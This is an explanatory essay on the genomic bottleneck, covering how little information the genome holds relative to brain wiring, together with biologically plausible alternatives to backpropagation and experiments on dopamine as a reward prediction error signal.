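# What the genome specifies about the brain: learning rules, wiring, rewards or timing

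## How much can the genome say about the brain, and what kinds of thing could it say?

The human genome is the complete set of DNA that a person inherits. It guides the growth of a brain with about a hundred billion nerve cells, but it holds no more data than an hour or so of streaming video. Its small size limits how much brain structure parents can pass on to their children, a constraint neuroscientists call the genomic bottleneck.

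The genome does pass on some information about the brain, because human children reliably grow human brains. Researchers disagree about what that information mostly specifies. It might be how the connections between nerve cells change with learning, the layout of the brain's regions, which situations feel good or bad, or the order in which parts of the brain mature. The answer also matters to people who build artificial intelligence, because the designer of a machine comparable to a baby would have to supply, in some form, whatever the baby inherits. The machine could in principle learn the rest from experience, as the baby does.

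### Some anatomy and genetics

A neuron is a nerve cell, which receives signals from other cells and sends out electrical pulses. Neurons affect one another at synapses, the junctions between them, which can grow stronger or weaker with experience. Perception, language and planning depend heavily on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, sleep and body temperature. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and keeps breathing and other vital functions going.

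DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA, usually as the template for a protein. Regulatory DNA, which includes promoters and enhancers, controls when and where cells use their genes. A promoter is a site beside a gene where the copying machinery attaches, and an enhancer can raise the activity of a gene hundreds of thousands of bases away. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA, so types of neurons differ mainly in which genes are active.

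### From 775 megabytes to a few

The genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

Published figures for this same genome range from 750 megabytes to 3 gigabytes because of differences in rounding and in how the bases are counted and stored. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an online chat between an essayist and an AI safety researcher about artificial general intelligence, uses 750 megabytes, based on a rounded 3 billion bases. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, rounds up to an upper limit of about 1 gigabyte. Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, gets 1.5 gigabytes by counting both copies of the genome, one from each parent, although the two are almost identical. Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*,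 a podcast interview from December 2025, gives 3 gigabytes, the size if each base takes up a whole byte, as a letter does in a text file.

All of these are storage capacities. A better measure of content is description length, the number of bits needed to write a specification down, and repetitive or meaningless DNA adds little to it. Ordinary compression doesn't help much in estimating description length, because a compression program can't distinguish DNA that does something for the body from DNA that doesn't, and has to store both exactly. According to Dynomight, the best programs shrink a single copy of the genome by only about 25 percent, which would still leave around 580 megabytes.

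Natural selection offers a way to separate the two. If a stretch of DNA matters, people who carry a damaged version tend to leave fewer descendants, and the damage disappears from the population. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compares the genomes of pairs of mammals to locate insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove bases. In DNA without a function, these land more or less at random, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable distribution. Real genomes contain more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this distribution predicts, and the size of the excess gives an estimate of how much DNA is protected by selection.

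Estimates of how much DNA selection protects depend on which species are compared, because species gain and lose functional DNA as they evolve. Humans and mice share only about 69 million protected bases, or 2.2 percent of the human genome. More closely related pairs share more. Rands and colleagues extrapolated this trend to zero evolutionary distance and estimated that selection currently protects 8.2 percent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. That is about 253 million bases, or 64 megabytes.

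This figure is extrapolated from data, and its stated range leaves out some sources of error, such as the assumption that all elements of one class turn over at the same rate. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (2010) supports the figure with a different method, which found about 7 percent of the genome conserved in an alignment of humans with 33 other mammals. A comparison across mammals misses recent additions, such as regulatory DNA conserved only in primates. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) reports signs of continuing selection on this DNA in humans.

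A much larger figure comes from ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, which found some biochemical activity across roughly 80 percent of it, or 620 megabytes. But activity is weak evidence of usefulness. Cells copy a lot of DNA into RNA that they then discard, and Rands and colleagues conclude that losing much of the active sequence would not reduce survival or reproduction. For estimating how much the genome can specify about the brain, 64 megabytes is the better starting point. Even that is probably too high, since many protected bases can tolerate some substitutions and so carry less than two bits each.

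Dynomight proposes a stricter standard: the shortest DNA that would still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities. Dynomight guesses that one could remove at least 75 percent of the genome but no more than 98 percent, and calculates that 60 to 750 megabytes would remain. That calculation mistakenly applies the conversion of two bits per base twice, so the corrected range is 30 to 375 megabytes. Dynomight stresses that nobody knows the true value.

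Those 64 megabytes have to build the whole body. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Patel that people share many genes with yeast because so much of a genome goes into basic cell functions such as getting energy, recycling waste and dividing. There is no measurement of how much remains for the brain, and Marblestone had no figure to offer when Patel asked for one in bases. In Alexander and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gets from 750 megabytes to 7.5 by supposing that 90 percent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest holds "neural wiring algorithms". The first supposition leaves 10 percent, close to the measured 8.2 percent, but the second is a round number that he introduces with "let's say". Taking a tenth of the 64 megabytes gives about 6.

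Some of that must go to reflexes that keep the animal alive and have little to do with intelligence. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a 2026 review, gives the example of swallowing. To swallow safely, an animal needs a brainstem circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in the right sequence while adjusting to breathing, so that food stays out of the airway, and to what is in the mouth and stomach. According to the review, there are hundreds of inborn behaviour patterns of this kind. If they took up half of the 6 megabytes, about 3 would remain for everything that bears on cognition, but the half is as arbitrary as the tenth. It may not even be possible to separate the two cleanly, since the same gene can be used in the liver, in a reflex circuit and in the cortex.

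So "a few megabytes" comes from taking a measured ceiling of about 64 megabytes and lowering it by two guesses. A reader commenting on the copy of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, asked what would happen to the argument if the true figure were 75 megabytes instead of 7.5. That figure is hard to justify for the brain alone, because it exceeds the best estimate for the entire body. It is still a fair test of any conclusion that depends on the size of the genome, and the first such conclusion easily holds at 75 megabytes.

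### The length of a full wiring list

The neuroscientist Zador calculated how much information the genome would need to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 10^3 synapses, for a total of at least 10^14 synapses. Identifying each synapse's target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. A list of 10^14 synapses would therefore take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 460 terabytes, not including the strength of each synapse.

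The whole genome holds 6.2 × 10^9 bits, so the list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly higher than these numbers give. For a brain budget of 6 megabytes, the list is more than 70 million times too long. Multiplying that budget by ten, as in the forum question, would still leave the list more than 7 million times too long.

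Under other assumptions, the list of connections is still far larger than the genome. In the 2020 lecture *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, Koulakov considers only the cortex, assumes fewer neurons (10^10) with more synapses each (10^4), and arrives at about 400 terabytes. Naming a target anywhere in the brain takes about 37 bits. If each neuron could reach only 10,000 nearby candidates, it would take about 13 bits, but the list would still be more than 200,000 times the size of the genome.

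The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could hold a complete wiring list many times over. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table marking which of them connect to which needs about 91,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Its genome can store about 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The wiring is in fact nearly the same from one worm of an inbred strain to the next.

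A human genome has to use wiring rules instead. Zador separately notes that many animals function well at birth or soon after, and argues that much of their behaviour is therefore innate and encoded by such rules. The rules can be very short. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which produces a grid of any size. Under a slightly more complex rule, cells carry chemical markers on their surfaces and form synapses only with cells that carry a matching marker. Development can also repeat the same small circuit many times, so a bigger brain hardly needs a longer description.

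Rules don't supply the missing 10^15 bits, however. A network built from a short rule is regular, and its description length is no greater than that of the rule plus its input. Adult brains differ from one another in detail, and the extra detail has to come from experience or from chance events during growth. A comment on the LessWrong post *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares this to a machine-learning project, in which the source code often contains far less information than the trained model it produces.

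### Four things a few megabytes could describe

A comparison with machine learning helps sort the possibilities. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, which play roughly the part of synapses. The programmer writes a training program to adjust the weights rather than setting them by hand. The main ingredients of that program, as Marblestone lists them in Patel, include the architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the cost functions that define success. The genome could hold a counterpart to any of these.

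A learning rule specifies how a synapse's strength changes in response to the signals that reach it. The corresponding part of a machine-learning program is the update step, which usually relies on backpropagation. This algorithm passes error signals backwards through the network's layers to compute exactly how each weight affects the network's error. The code for the update step can be very short because the same rule applies to every weight.

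Architecture means which regions and cell types exist and how they are connected before learning begins. In an artificial neural network, the equivalent is the code that sets the number of layers, the connections between them, and the starting weights. A larger network needs little extra code. Marblestone notes that the code for an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is barely longer than the code for a three-layer one.

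An innate reward is a signal, specified by the genome, that marks a situation as good or bad for the animal. It corresponds to the reward function or loss function, the formula that scores a network's behaviour or output during training. For the chess program AlphaZero, the score was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Animals seem to need many more such signals. The examples in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* include pain, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment.

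The last candidate is developmental timing, which covers when cells form, when regions mature, and when synapses change most readily. Programmers similarly use training schedules, which can change the speed of learning during training or set a curriculum, an order of material that usually runs from easy to hard.

These categories sometimes overlap. Marblestone, for instance, suspects that evolution built many separate cost functions that switch on at different stages of development, which would involve both reward and timing. The genome may well contain all four categories. One commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* pictures the 7.5 megabytes as much like an ordinary code repository, containing several learning algorithms with their network designs and settings, a reward function, and "odds and ends" such as the control of heart rate. The comparison is imperfect because a genome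 works only inside a living cell that reads it.

### An illustrative budget

Despite that limit, we can still ask whether learning rules, wiring, rewards and timing would all fit in the genome. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much space a reasonably detailed specification of each would need. Nobody has found such specifications stored as tables in the genome.

| Content | Assumed specification | Size |
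|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | 10 one-byte parameters for each of 10,000 pairs of cell types | 100 kB |
| Architecture | a 180 by 180 table of links between brain areas, one byte per link | 32 kB |
| Innate rewards | 1,000 rules of 100 bytes each | 100 kB |
| Developmental timing | activity levels of 1,000 genes at 20 stages, one byte each | 20 kB |
| **Total** | | **252 kB** |

The 10,000 pairs come from matching each of 100 types of sending neuron with each of 100 types of receiving neuron. The allowance for rewards is based on a remark by Patel, who supposed that each reward might take a line of code and the whole set a thousand lines.

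The total is about a quarter of a megabyte, or 4 percent of a 6-megabyte budget. If all four entries were ten times as large, they would need 2.5 megabytes and would still fit, even after the deduction for reflexes.

The genome probably can't hold a separately tuned learning rule for every pair of cell types. Atlases of the mouse brain distinguish thousands of types. Even 1,000 types make a million possible pairs, and at ten bytes per pair their rules would take up 10 megabytes, more than the assumed allowance for the entire brain. Many pairs would have to share a rule, or have no connection that needs one.

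The genome is far too small to contain a list of synapses, however much of its DNA is junk. We can conclude little else from its size. A few megabytes have room for a detailed version of each of the other candidates, so size alone can't show whether the genome specifies learning rules, architecture, rewards or timing.

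## Could neurons carry out backpropagation, or something simpler?

A learning rule fits easily in even a few megabytes, but neurons have to be able to follow it. Backpropagation, the usual method for artificial networks, uses information that real synapses don't appear to have. Some proposed substitutes approximate backpropagation by sending errors back through the brain's feedback connections. Simpler rules broadcast a single signal, such as a pulse of dopamine, to many synapses at once.

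### How backpropagation assigns credit

Credit assignment means working out which connections in a network caused an error or a success. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, give the example of a child learning the sounds of letters. After a parent corrects a mistake, synapses need to change in the child's auditory areas and also in associative and visual areas, which are several steps away from the wrong answer.

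A very small network is enough to show how backpropagation does this. It has one input x, one output y and two neurons in between, which make up its hidden layer. The weights v₁ and v₂ lead from the input to the hidden neurons, and the weights w₁ and w₂ lead from the hidden neurons to the output:

h₁ = f(v₁x), h₂ = f(v₂x)

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the hidden neurons, and f is the function that turns a neuron's input into its activity. A common choice of f leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope, f′, is 1 whenever the neuron is active.

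If the correct output is t, the error is e = t − y, and the goal of training is to make the loss, ½e², as small as possible. A small increase in v₁ raises h₁ by f′x times as much. This raises y by w₁ times the change in h₁, and the loss falls by e times the change in y. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these effects together, and backpropagation changes the weight in proportion to the result:

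Δv₁ = η × e × w₁ × f′ × x

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of each step. The outgoing weights have a shorter path, and their rule is Δw₁ = η × e × h₁.

Suppose that x is 2, both incoming weights are 0.5, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is −0.5, so that neuron 1 excites the output and neuron 2 inhibits it. Both hidden neurons then have an activity of 1, and the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the target is 1.5, the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are:

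Δv₁ = 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2

Δv₂ = 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) × 1 × 2 = −0.1

The weight into the excitatory neuron rises to 0.7 and the weight into the inhibitory neuron falls to 0.4. The output is now 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, so the error has halved.

The product e × w₁ is the error signal for hidden neuron 1. In a network with many outputs, a hidden neuron's error signal is the sum of all the output errors, each multiplied by the weight from that neuron to that output. In a deeper network, the same calculation repeats layer by layer, moving backward from the output.

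### The biological objections

The formula for Δv₁ contains w₁, the strength of a different synapse on a different cell. To use backpropagation, the brain would have to send each error back through a copy of the forward weights, and update the copy whenever those weights change. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains that signals do travel backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, but orders of magnitude too slowly for backpropagation. The brain also has many two-way connections, but neuroscientists don't believe that the strengths in the two directions match synapse by synapse.

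Timing is another difficulty. A computer runs the network forwards, stores every activity, and then sends the errors backwards without changing the stored values. In the brain, feedback normally changes the activity of the cells it reaches. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports separate forward and backward phases in the brain.

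Error signals also need to be able to take both positive and negative values. Hidden neuron 2 received a signal of −0.5 in the example, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them. Bartunov and colleagues count this among the weaker objections. A neuron could, for instance, represent a negative error by firing below its usual rate.

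### Ways to send errors backwards

Lillicrap and colleagues found a simple way to avoid weight transport. Their algorithm, feedback alignment, sends the errors back through fixed random weights. If these weights are 0.8 and 0.4 in the small network, the hidden neurons receive signals of 0.8 and 0.4 instead of the 1 and −0.5 that backpropagation would send, and v₂ moves in the wrong direction. The output still improves, from 0.5 to 0.74. Small steps reduce the error as long as the two sets of signals, drawn as arrows, point less than 90 degrees apart, and here the angle is 53 degrees.

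The angle tends to shrink during training because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. When the output is too low, the positive feedback signal makes neuron 2 more active. The rule for outgoing weights, η × e × h₂, then raises w₂ in proportion to that activity. Over many examples w₂ drifts upwards from −0.5, and if it becomes positive, the feedback has the correct sign.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for backpropagation. Its error rate was still only 2.4 percent after Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the forward weights and half of the feedback weights, which left only a quarter of the neuron pairs connected in both directions. But its performance gets worse as networks get deeper, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, and it still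 sends signed errors along a separate pathway.

Whittington and Bogacz use predictive coding, a theory in which some neurons represent values and others, called error neurons, represent the difference between those values and the ones another layer predicts. During learning, the output takes on the target value, and the hidden activities shift to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. In the small network, the input alone predicts 1 for both h₁ and h₂, but they settle at about 1.44 and 0.78, so their error neurons settle at about 0.44 and −0.22. These errors are in the same proportion as backpropagation's 1 and −0.5. Each weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the error neuron's activity and the sending neuron's activity, so v₁ rises by 0.09 and v₂ falls by 0.04.

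This rule is Hebbian, meaning that it depends only on the activity of the two cells a synapse connects. Whittington and Bogacz show that, for certain parameters, the model's weight changes converge to those of backpropagation. But the model needs extra neurons and time to settle, and its error neurons have to represent negative values. Errors also have to travel back through weights equal to those that carried the predictions. A Hebbian rule can keep the two sets of weights equal if they start equal, because the connections in both directions join the same two cells, but the exact match this requires is biologically doubtful.

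Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that settling before learning is an advantage. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the pattern of activity that learning should produce, then changes its weights to make that pattern permanent. In one of their examples, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon, but an ear injury stops it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less of the salmon smell, even though the salmon are still there. In prospective configuration, the shift in hidden activity reveals this side effect before any weights change, so other weights can compensate for it. If Song and colleagues are right, theories of how the brain learns should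 not be judged by how closely they match backpropagation.

Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, do without error neurons. Their network first settles on an answer freely. A weak force then nudges the output towards the target, and the disturbance spreads back through the hidden layers until the network settles again. The weight between two neurons changes according to the difference that the nudge makes:

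Δw = (η / β) × (product of their firing rates after the nudge − product before it)

Here β is the strength of the nudge. As β approaches zero, this rule follows the gradient of the loss, as backpropagation does. No neuron has to fire at a negative rate, because the error is a difference between two ordinary states of the same cells. The method still needs two phases and equal weights in both directions.

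Other models store the error inside the neuron. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, receive much of their input from lower areas on dendrites near the cell body, and much of their feedback from higher areas on a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the brain. *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (Sacramento et al., 2018) describes a model in which nearby inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback that normally arrives on the long branch. When something pushes the output towards a different value, the cancellation is incomplete, and the leftover voltage in the branch acts as the error signal. Forward activity and feedback can run at the same time, so the model needs no separate phases.

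Burst-dependent plasticity, which Payeur and colleagues proposed in 2021, handles negative errors in a similar way. A burst is a rapid cluster of pulses. In this model, input from below determines how often a neuron fires, while feedback on the long branch determines what fraction of its firing comes in bursts. Synapses onto the neuron strengthen when this fraction is above its recent average and weaken when it is below. The same axon can carry both signals because some synapses respond mainly to bursts and others mainly to isolated pulses.

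Later models combine these ideas. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a network of multi-compartment neurons and dedicated error neurons that learns continuously, without phases. At least one published model therefore answers each of the main objections. It is still unknown whether the cortex contains any of these circuits.

### What one broadcast signal can teach

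All of the methods above depend on detailed feedback. A three-factor rule can work with much less. It combines the activity of the two neurons at a synapse with a third signal from elsewhere:

weight change = learning rate × third signal × eligibility trace

The eligibility trace is a fading mark at the synapse that records recent joint activity until the third signal arrives. *TESS* (2025) gives a general form in which the trace decays at each time step while new activity adds to it. If half of the trace remains after each step, a reward that comes two steps late changes the synapse a quarter as much as an immediate one.

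In the simplest version, the third signal indicates only whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and every synapse receives the same value. In *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025), for example, the expected outcome is a running average of recent rewards. The network has to learn by trial and error, so its neurons need some random variation.

The same update can be done this way if the activity of each hidden neuron varies at random by 0.1 above or below its usual value of 1. The eligibility trace is the input, 2, multiplied by this deviation, and the third signal is the drop in the loss compared with a trial without variation. The learning rate is 10, to make up for the small deviations.

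| Deviation of neuron 1 | Deviation of neuron 2 | Third signal (rounded) | Change in v₁ | Change in v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.15 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.15 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.2** | **−0.1** |

The average update is exactly that of backpropagation, but no single trial produces that update. The change in v₁ is too large or too small because the third signal also reflects what neuron 2 happened to do. In half of the trials, v₂ moves in the wrong direction.

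More neurons make this much worse. With N hidden neurons whose outgoing weights are all equally strong, the third signal contains one contribution from any given neuron and N − 1 from the others. The others' contributions are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out to zero over many trials, but in a single trial they typically add up to √(N − 1) times the size of the neuron's own contribution. With 10,001 neurons, the noise is 100 times as large as the useful signal, and averaging over about 10,000 trials is needed to reduce it to the size of the signal.

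Lillicrap and colleagues found that, in a small linear network, even a fast form of reinforcement learning that sent the same reward to every neuron learned slowly, whereas backpropagation and feedback alignment quickly brought the error close to zero.

Giving each neuron its own signal removes the noise. If hidden neuron 1 receives an error signal of e × w₁ = 1 and its trace is f′ × x = 2, the three-factor rule gives a change of 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 in a single trial. For neuron 2, it gives 0.1 × (−0.5) × 2 = −0.1. Backpropagation makes the same updates. The formula therefore covers both trial-and-error learning and backpropagation, depending on what the third signal contains. It also covers feedback alignment, in which each neuron receives an approximate signal.

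Dopamine and other neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust many synapses at once, probably can't carry such detailed signals by themselves. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* describes the usual view that they are not specific enough for the credit assignment that backpropagation performs. *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* offers a compromise by adding a fourth factor to the rule, so that a synapse strengthens only if it has a trace, dopamine is present and the receiving neuron fires bursts again. In the paper's simulation, dopamine alone strengthened every synapse that had a trace, while the extra condition made the effect more selective.

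Traces also help with errors that unfold over time. In a network with loops, an early pulse can affect the output much later. The standard method, backpropagation through time, stores the whole history of activity and works through it in reverse, which seems even harder for a brain than ordinary backpropagation. *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020) proposes e-prop, which only runs forwards. Each synapse keeps a trace of how a small change in its weight would have altered the firing of the receiving neuron. E-prop then combines this trace with a feedback signal specific to that neuron, as *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) explains. The results approach those of backpropagation through time, but they rely on this individual feedback and don't show that a uniform dopamine signal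 would be enough.

### Performance on hard tasks

For a long time, researchers tested these rules mainly on easy problems such as MNIST. Bartunov and colleagues tested them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Feedback alignment misclassified 93 percent of the test images, compared with 71 percent for backpropagation in the same network. Variants of target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity to match, got 98 to 99 percent wrong.

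Much of that gap has since closed for rules that send errors backwards. E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, trained a 13-layer network that correctly classified 93.92 percent of the small pictures in CIFAR-10, about as many as a similar network trained with backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, came within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation on full-size ImageNet.

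Other results come from *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) and from a survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026). The accuracy figures below can be compared only within a row, because the networks differ.

| Rule | Correct on ImageNet | Backpropagation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, 2018 | 6.9% | 28.6% | Bartunov and colleagues |
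| Weight Mirror, 2019 | 76.6% | 77.1% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Forward-Forward, 2025 | 26.2% | 76.2% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Equilibrium propagation, 2026 | 66.2% | 67.7% | Kerjan and colleagues |
| Direct feedback alignment, 2026 | 44.2% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| The same with learned nonlinear feedback, 2026 | 61.3% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |

Weight Mirror adjusts the feedback weights until they resemble the forward ones. Its near-perfect score suggests that weight transport is no longer much of an obstacle, as long as the feedback connections can learn too. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each part of the network through fixed random weights. Lin and colleagues replaced these weights with small networks that learn, which recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. But their ImageNet experiments still used ordinary gradients within each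 of three large modules, so they don't show that every layer can learn without backpropagation.

Forward-Forward sends no errors between layers. Each layer learns on its own to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. As of June 2026, Al Mubasher and Awad had found no strictly local rule of this kind that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-type language model. Equilibrium propagation isn't strictly local in this sense, because the effect of the nudge still has to travel back through the layers.

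Language models are a harder test. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) describes a GPT-2-style model in which most of the network learned from only a few single-number measurements per step, much like the broadcast signal above. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word where lower is better, was 386.7, against 149.6 for backpropagation with the same amount of text. A separately tuned backpropagation run reached 75.5. The paper attributes the gap to the small number of measurements, which is what we would expect from the noise calculation.

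These benchmarks are imperfect evidence about the brain. A child doesn't learn from a million labelled photographs, and a rule that performs poorly might do better with help from innate structure or other forms of plasticity. A rule's success can also mislead if the network does something that neurons may be unable to do. The network of Kerjan and colleagues is convolutional, so it applies identical weights at every position in an image, and Bartunov and colleagues point out that real neurons have no known way to keep their weights identical. Still, people learn many complex skills that evolution could not have prepared them for, so a rule that fails on every hard task is a poor candidate for the main learning rule in the cortex.

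### What the genome would have to specify

Many classical learning rules are simple polynomials in a synapse's weight and the activity of the two neurons it connects. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) uses this observation to search for rules automatically. A few coefficients can describe such a rule, so most of the genetic instructions would specify the cells and wiring that supply its inputs.

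To let neurons approximate backpropagation, the genome would have to direct feedback axons to the right areas and the right part of each cell. Models that represent errors in dendrites also need pyramidal cells with electrically separate branches, and inhibitory cells whose activity comes to match the feedback. Predictive coding needs error neurons paired with value neurons, and burst-dependent plasticity needs synapses that respond differently to bursts and isolated pulses. The genome doesn't have to set the strength of each feedback connection, since these can start out random and, in Weight Mirror, improve with learning. But much of the information it supplies would still describe architecture.

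A broadcast rule needs far less wiring. A small group of cells with widely branching axons can release the third signal, and the receiving synapses need receptors for it. Those synapses also need a chain of molecular reactions that keeps the trace until the reward arrives, and neuroscientists can measure how long the trace lasts in living tissue. The rule also needs random variation, some of which neurons supply anyway. The genome would also have to provide a way to judge outcomes as good or bad, which ultimately requires innate rewards. Because large networks learn so slowly from a broadcast signal, an animal that relied on it alone would need either a lot of experience or a brain with much of its useful structure already in place.

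## What do measurements of changing synapses show?

A three-factor rule needs a trace that lasts until the third signal arrives. Researchers timed this trace in the mouse striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that receives much of the brain's dopamine. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, they used light to trigger excitatory input and dopamine release separately, with varying delays, and measured spines, tiny bumps on dendrites that carry excitatory synapses and swell as those synapses strengthen. Dopamine promoted this growth only when it came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input. A rule that depends only on the activity of the two connected neurons can't explain this result, because the same input had different effects depending on when dopamine followed.

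### What dopamine signals

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or tasted fruit juice. Unpleasant events, such as a puff of air to the hand, did not trigger these bursts.

In one task, a monkey received juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have come.

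Schultz and colleagues explain this pattern with temporal-difference learning, a machine-learning algorithm that predicts future reward and corrects itself from one moment to the next. Its error is:

δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received, V is the predicted future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1. Before training, every prediction is 0, so the error at the juice is 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 1. The error at the juice is now 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values match the burst of firing at the light, the missing response to the juice, and the dip in firing when the juice doesn't come.

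This quantity is called the reward prediction error. Different dopamine neurons responded similarly in the recordings, so the results fit a single signal broadcast to many synapses. But recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning, or rule out that another quantity would produce the same pattern.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed such a quantity in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). In their theory, the brain learns by looking back from a reward and checking whether a cue came before rewards more often than expected by chance. Dopamine then marks events whose causes are worth learning. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories make different predictions.

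In one test, mice that had never tasted a sugar solution received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The prediction error should have been largest for the first few drops and should then have fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. Their temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would not learn, but all of them did.

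Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, because its predictions depend on how the animal's brain represents time. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) investigated that possibility with 30 mice in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Water followed a particular odour 75 percent of the time. The researchers then gave some of the mice extra water in previously empty trials. Some of these mice received it without warning, while others first smelled a new odour that signalled it.

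In both cases, the chance of water without the original odour rose from 0 to 50 percent, and only half of all rewards followed that odour. A simple calculation of how well the two are linked, whether from odour to water or from water back to odour, therefore gives the same result for both groups. But unannounced water reduced both licking and the dopamine response after the original odour, while with announced water, licking stayed about the same and the dopamine response fell less.

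Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference, but only if the model also predicts rewards between trials and tracks the time between trials imperfectly. The response to an odour depends on how much the odour raises the prediction. Unannounced water raises the prediction before the odour arrives, so the odour raises it less. Announced water mostly raises the prediction after the new odour.

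*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine signals prediction errors. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disagrees, suggesting that mice may treat the two odours as partly interchangeable. If so, water announced by an odour still follows "a cue", which would protect the original association even if learning works backwards from rewards.

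Another challenge comes from the laboratory that ran the eleven tests. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar after a tone. The mice needed an average of 94 pairings to learn this when trials were 60 seconds apart, but 8.8 when they were 600 seconds apart. Total training time was about the same, because the mice learned roughly ten times as much from each pairing at the longer spacing. A temporal-difference model can reproduce this if someone adjusts its learning rate for each spacing, but the standard model doesn't predict the relationship.

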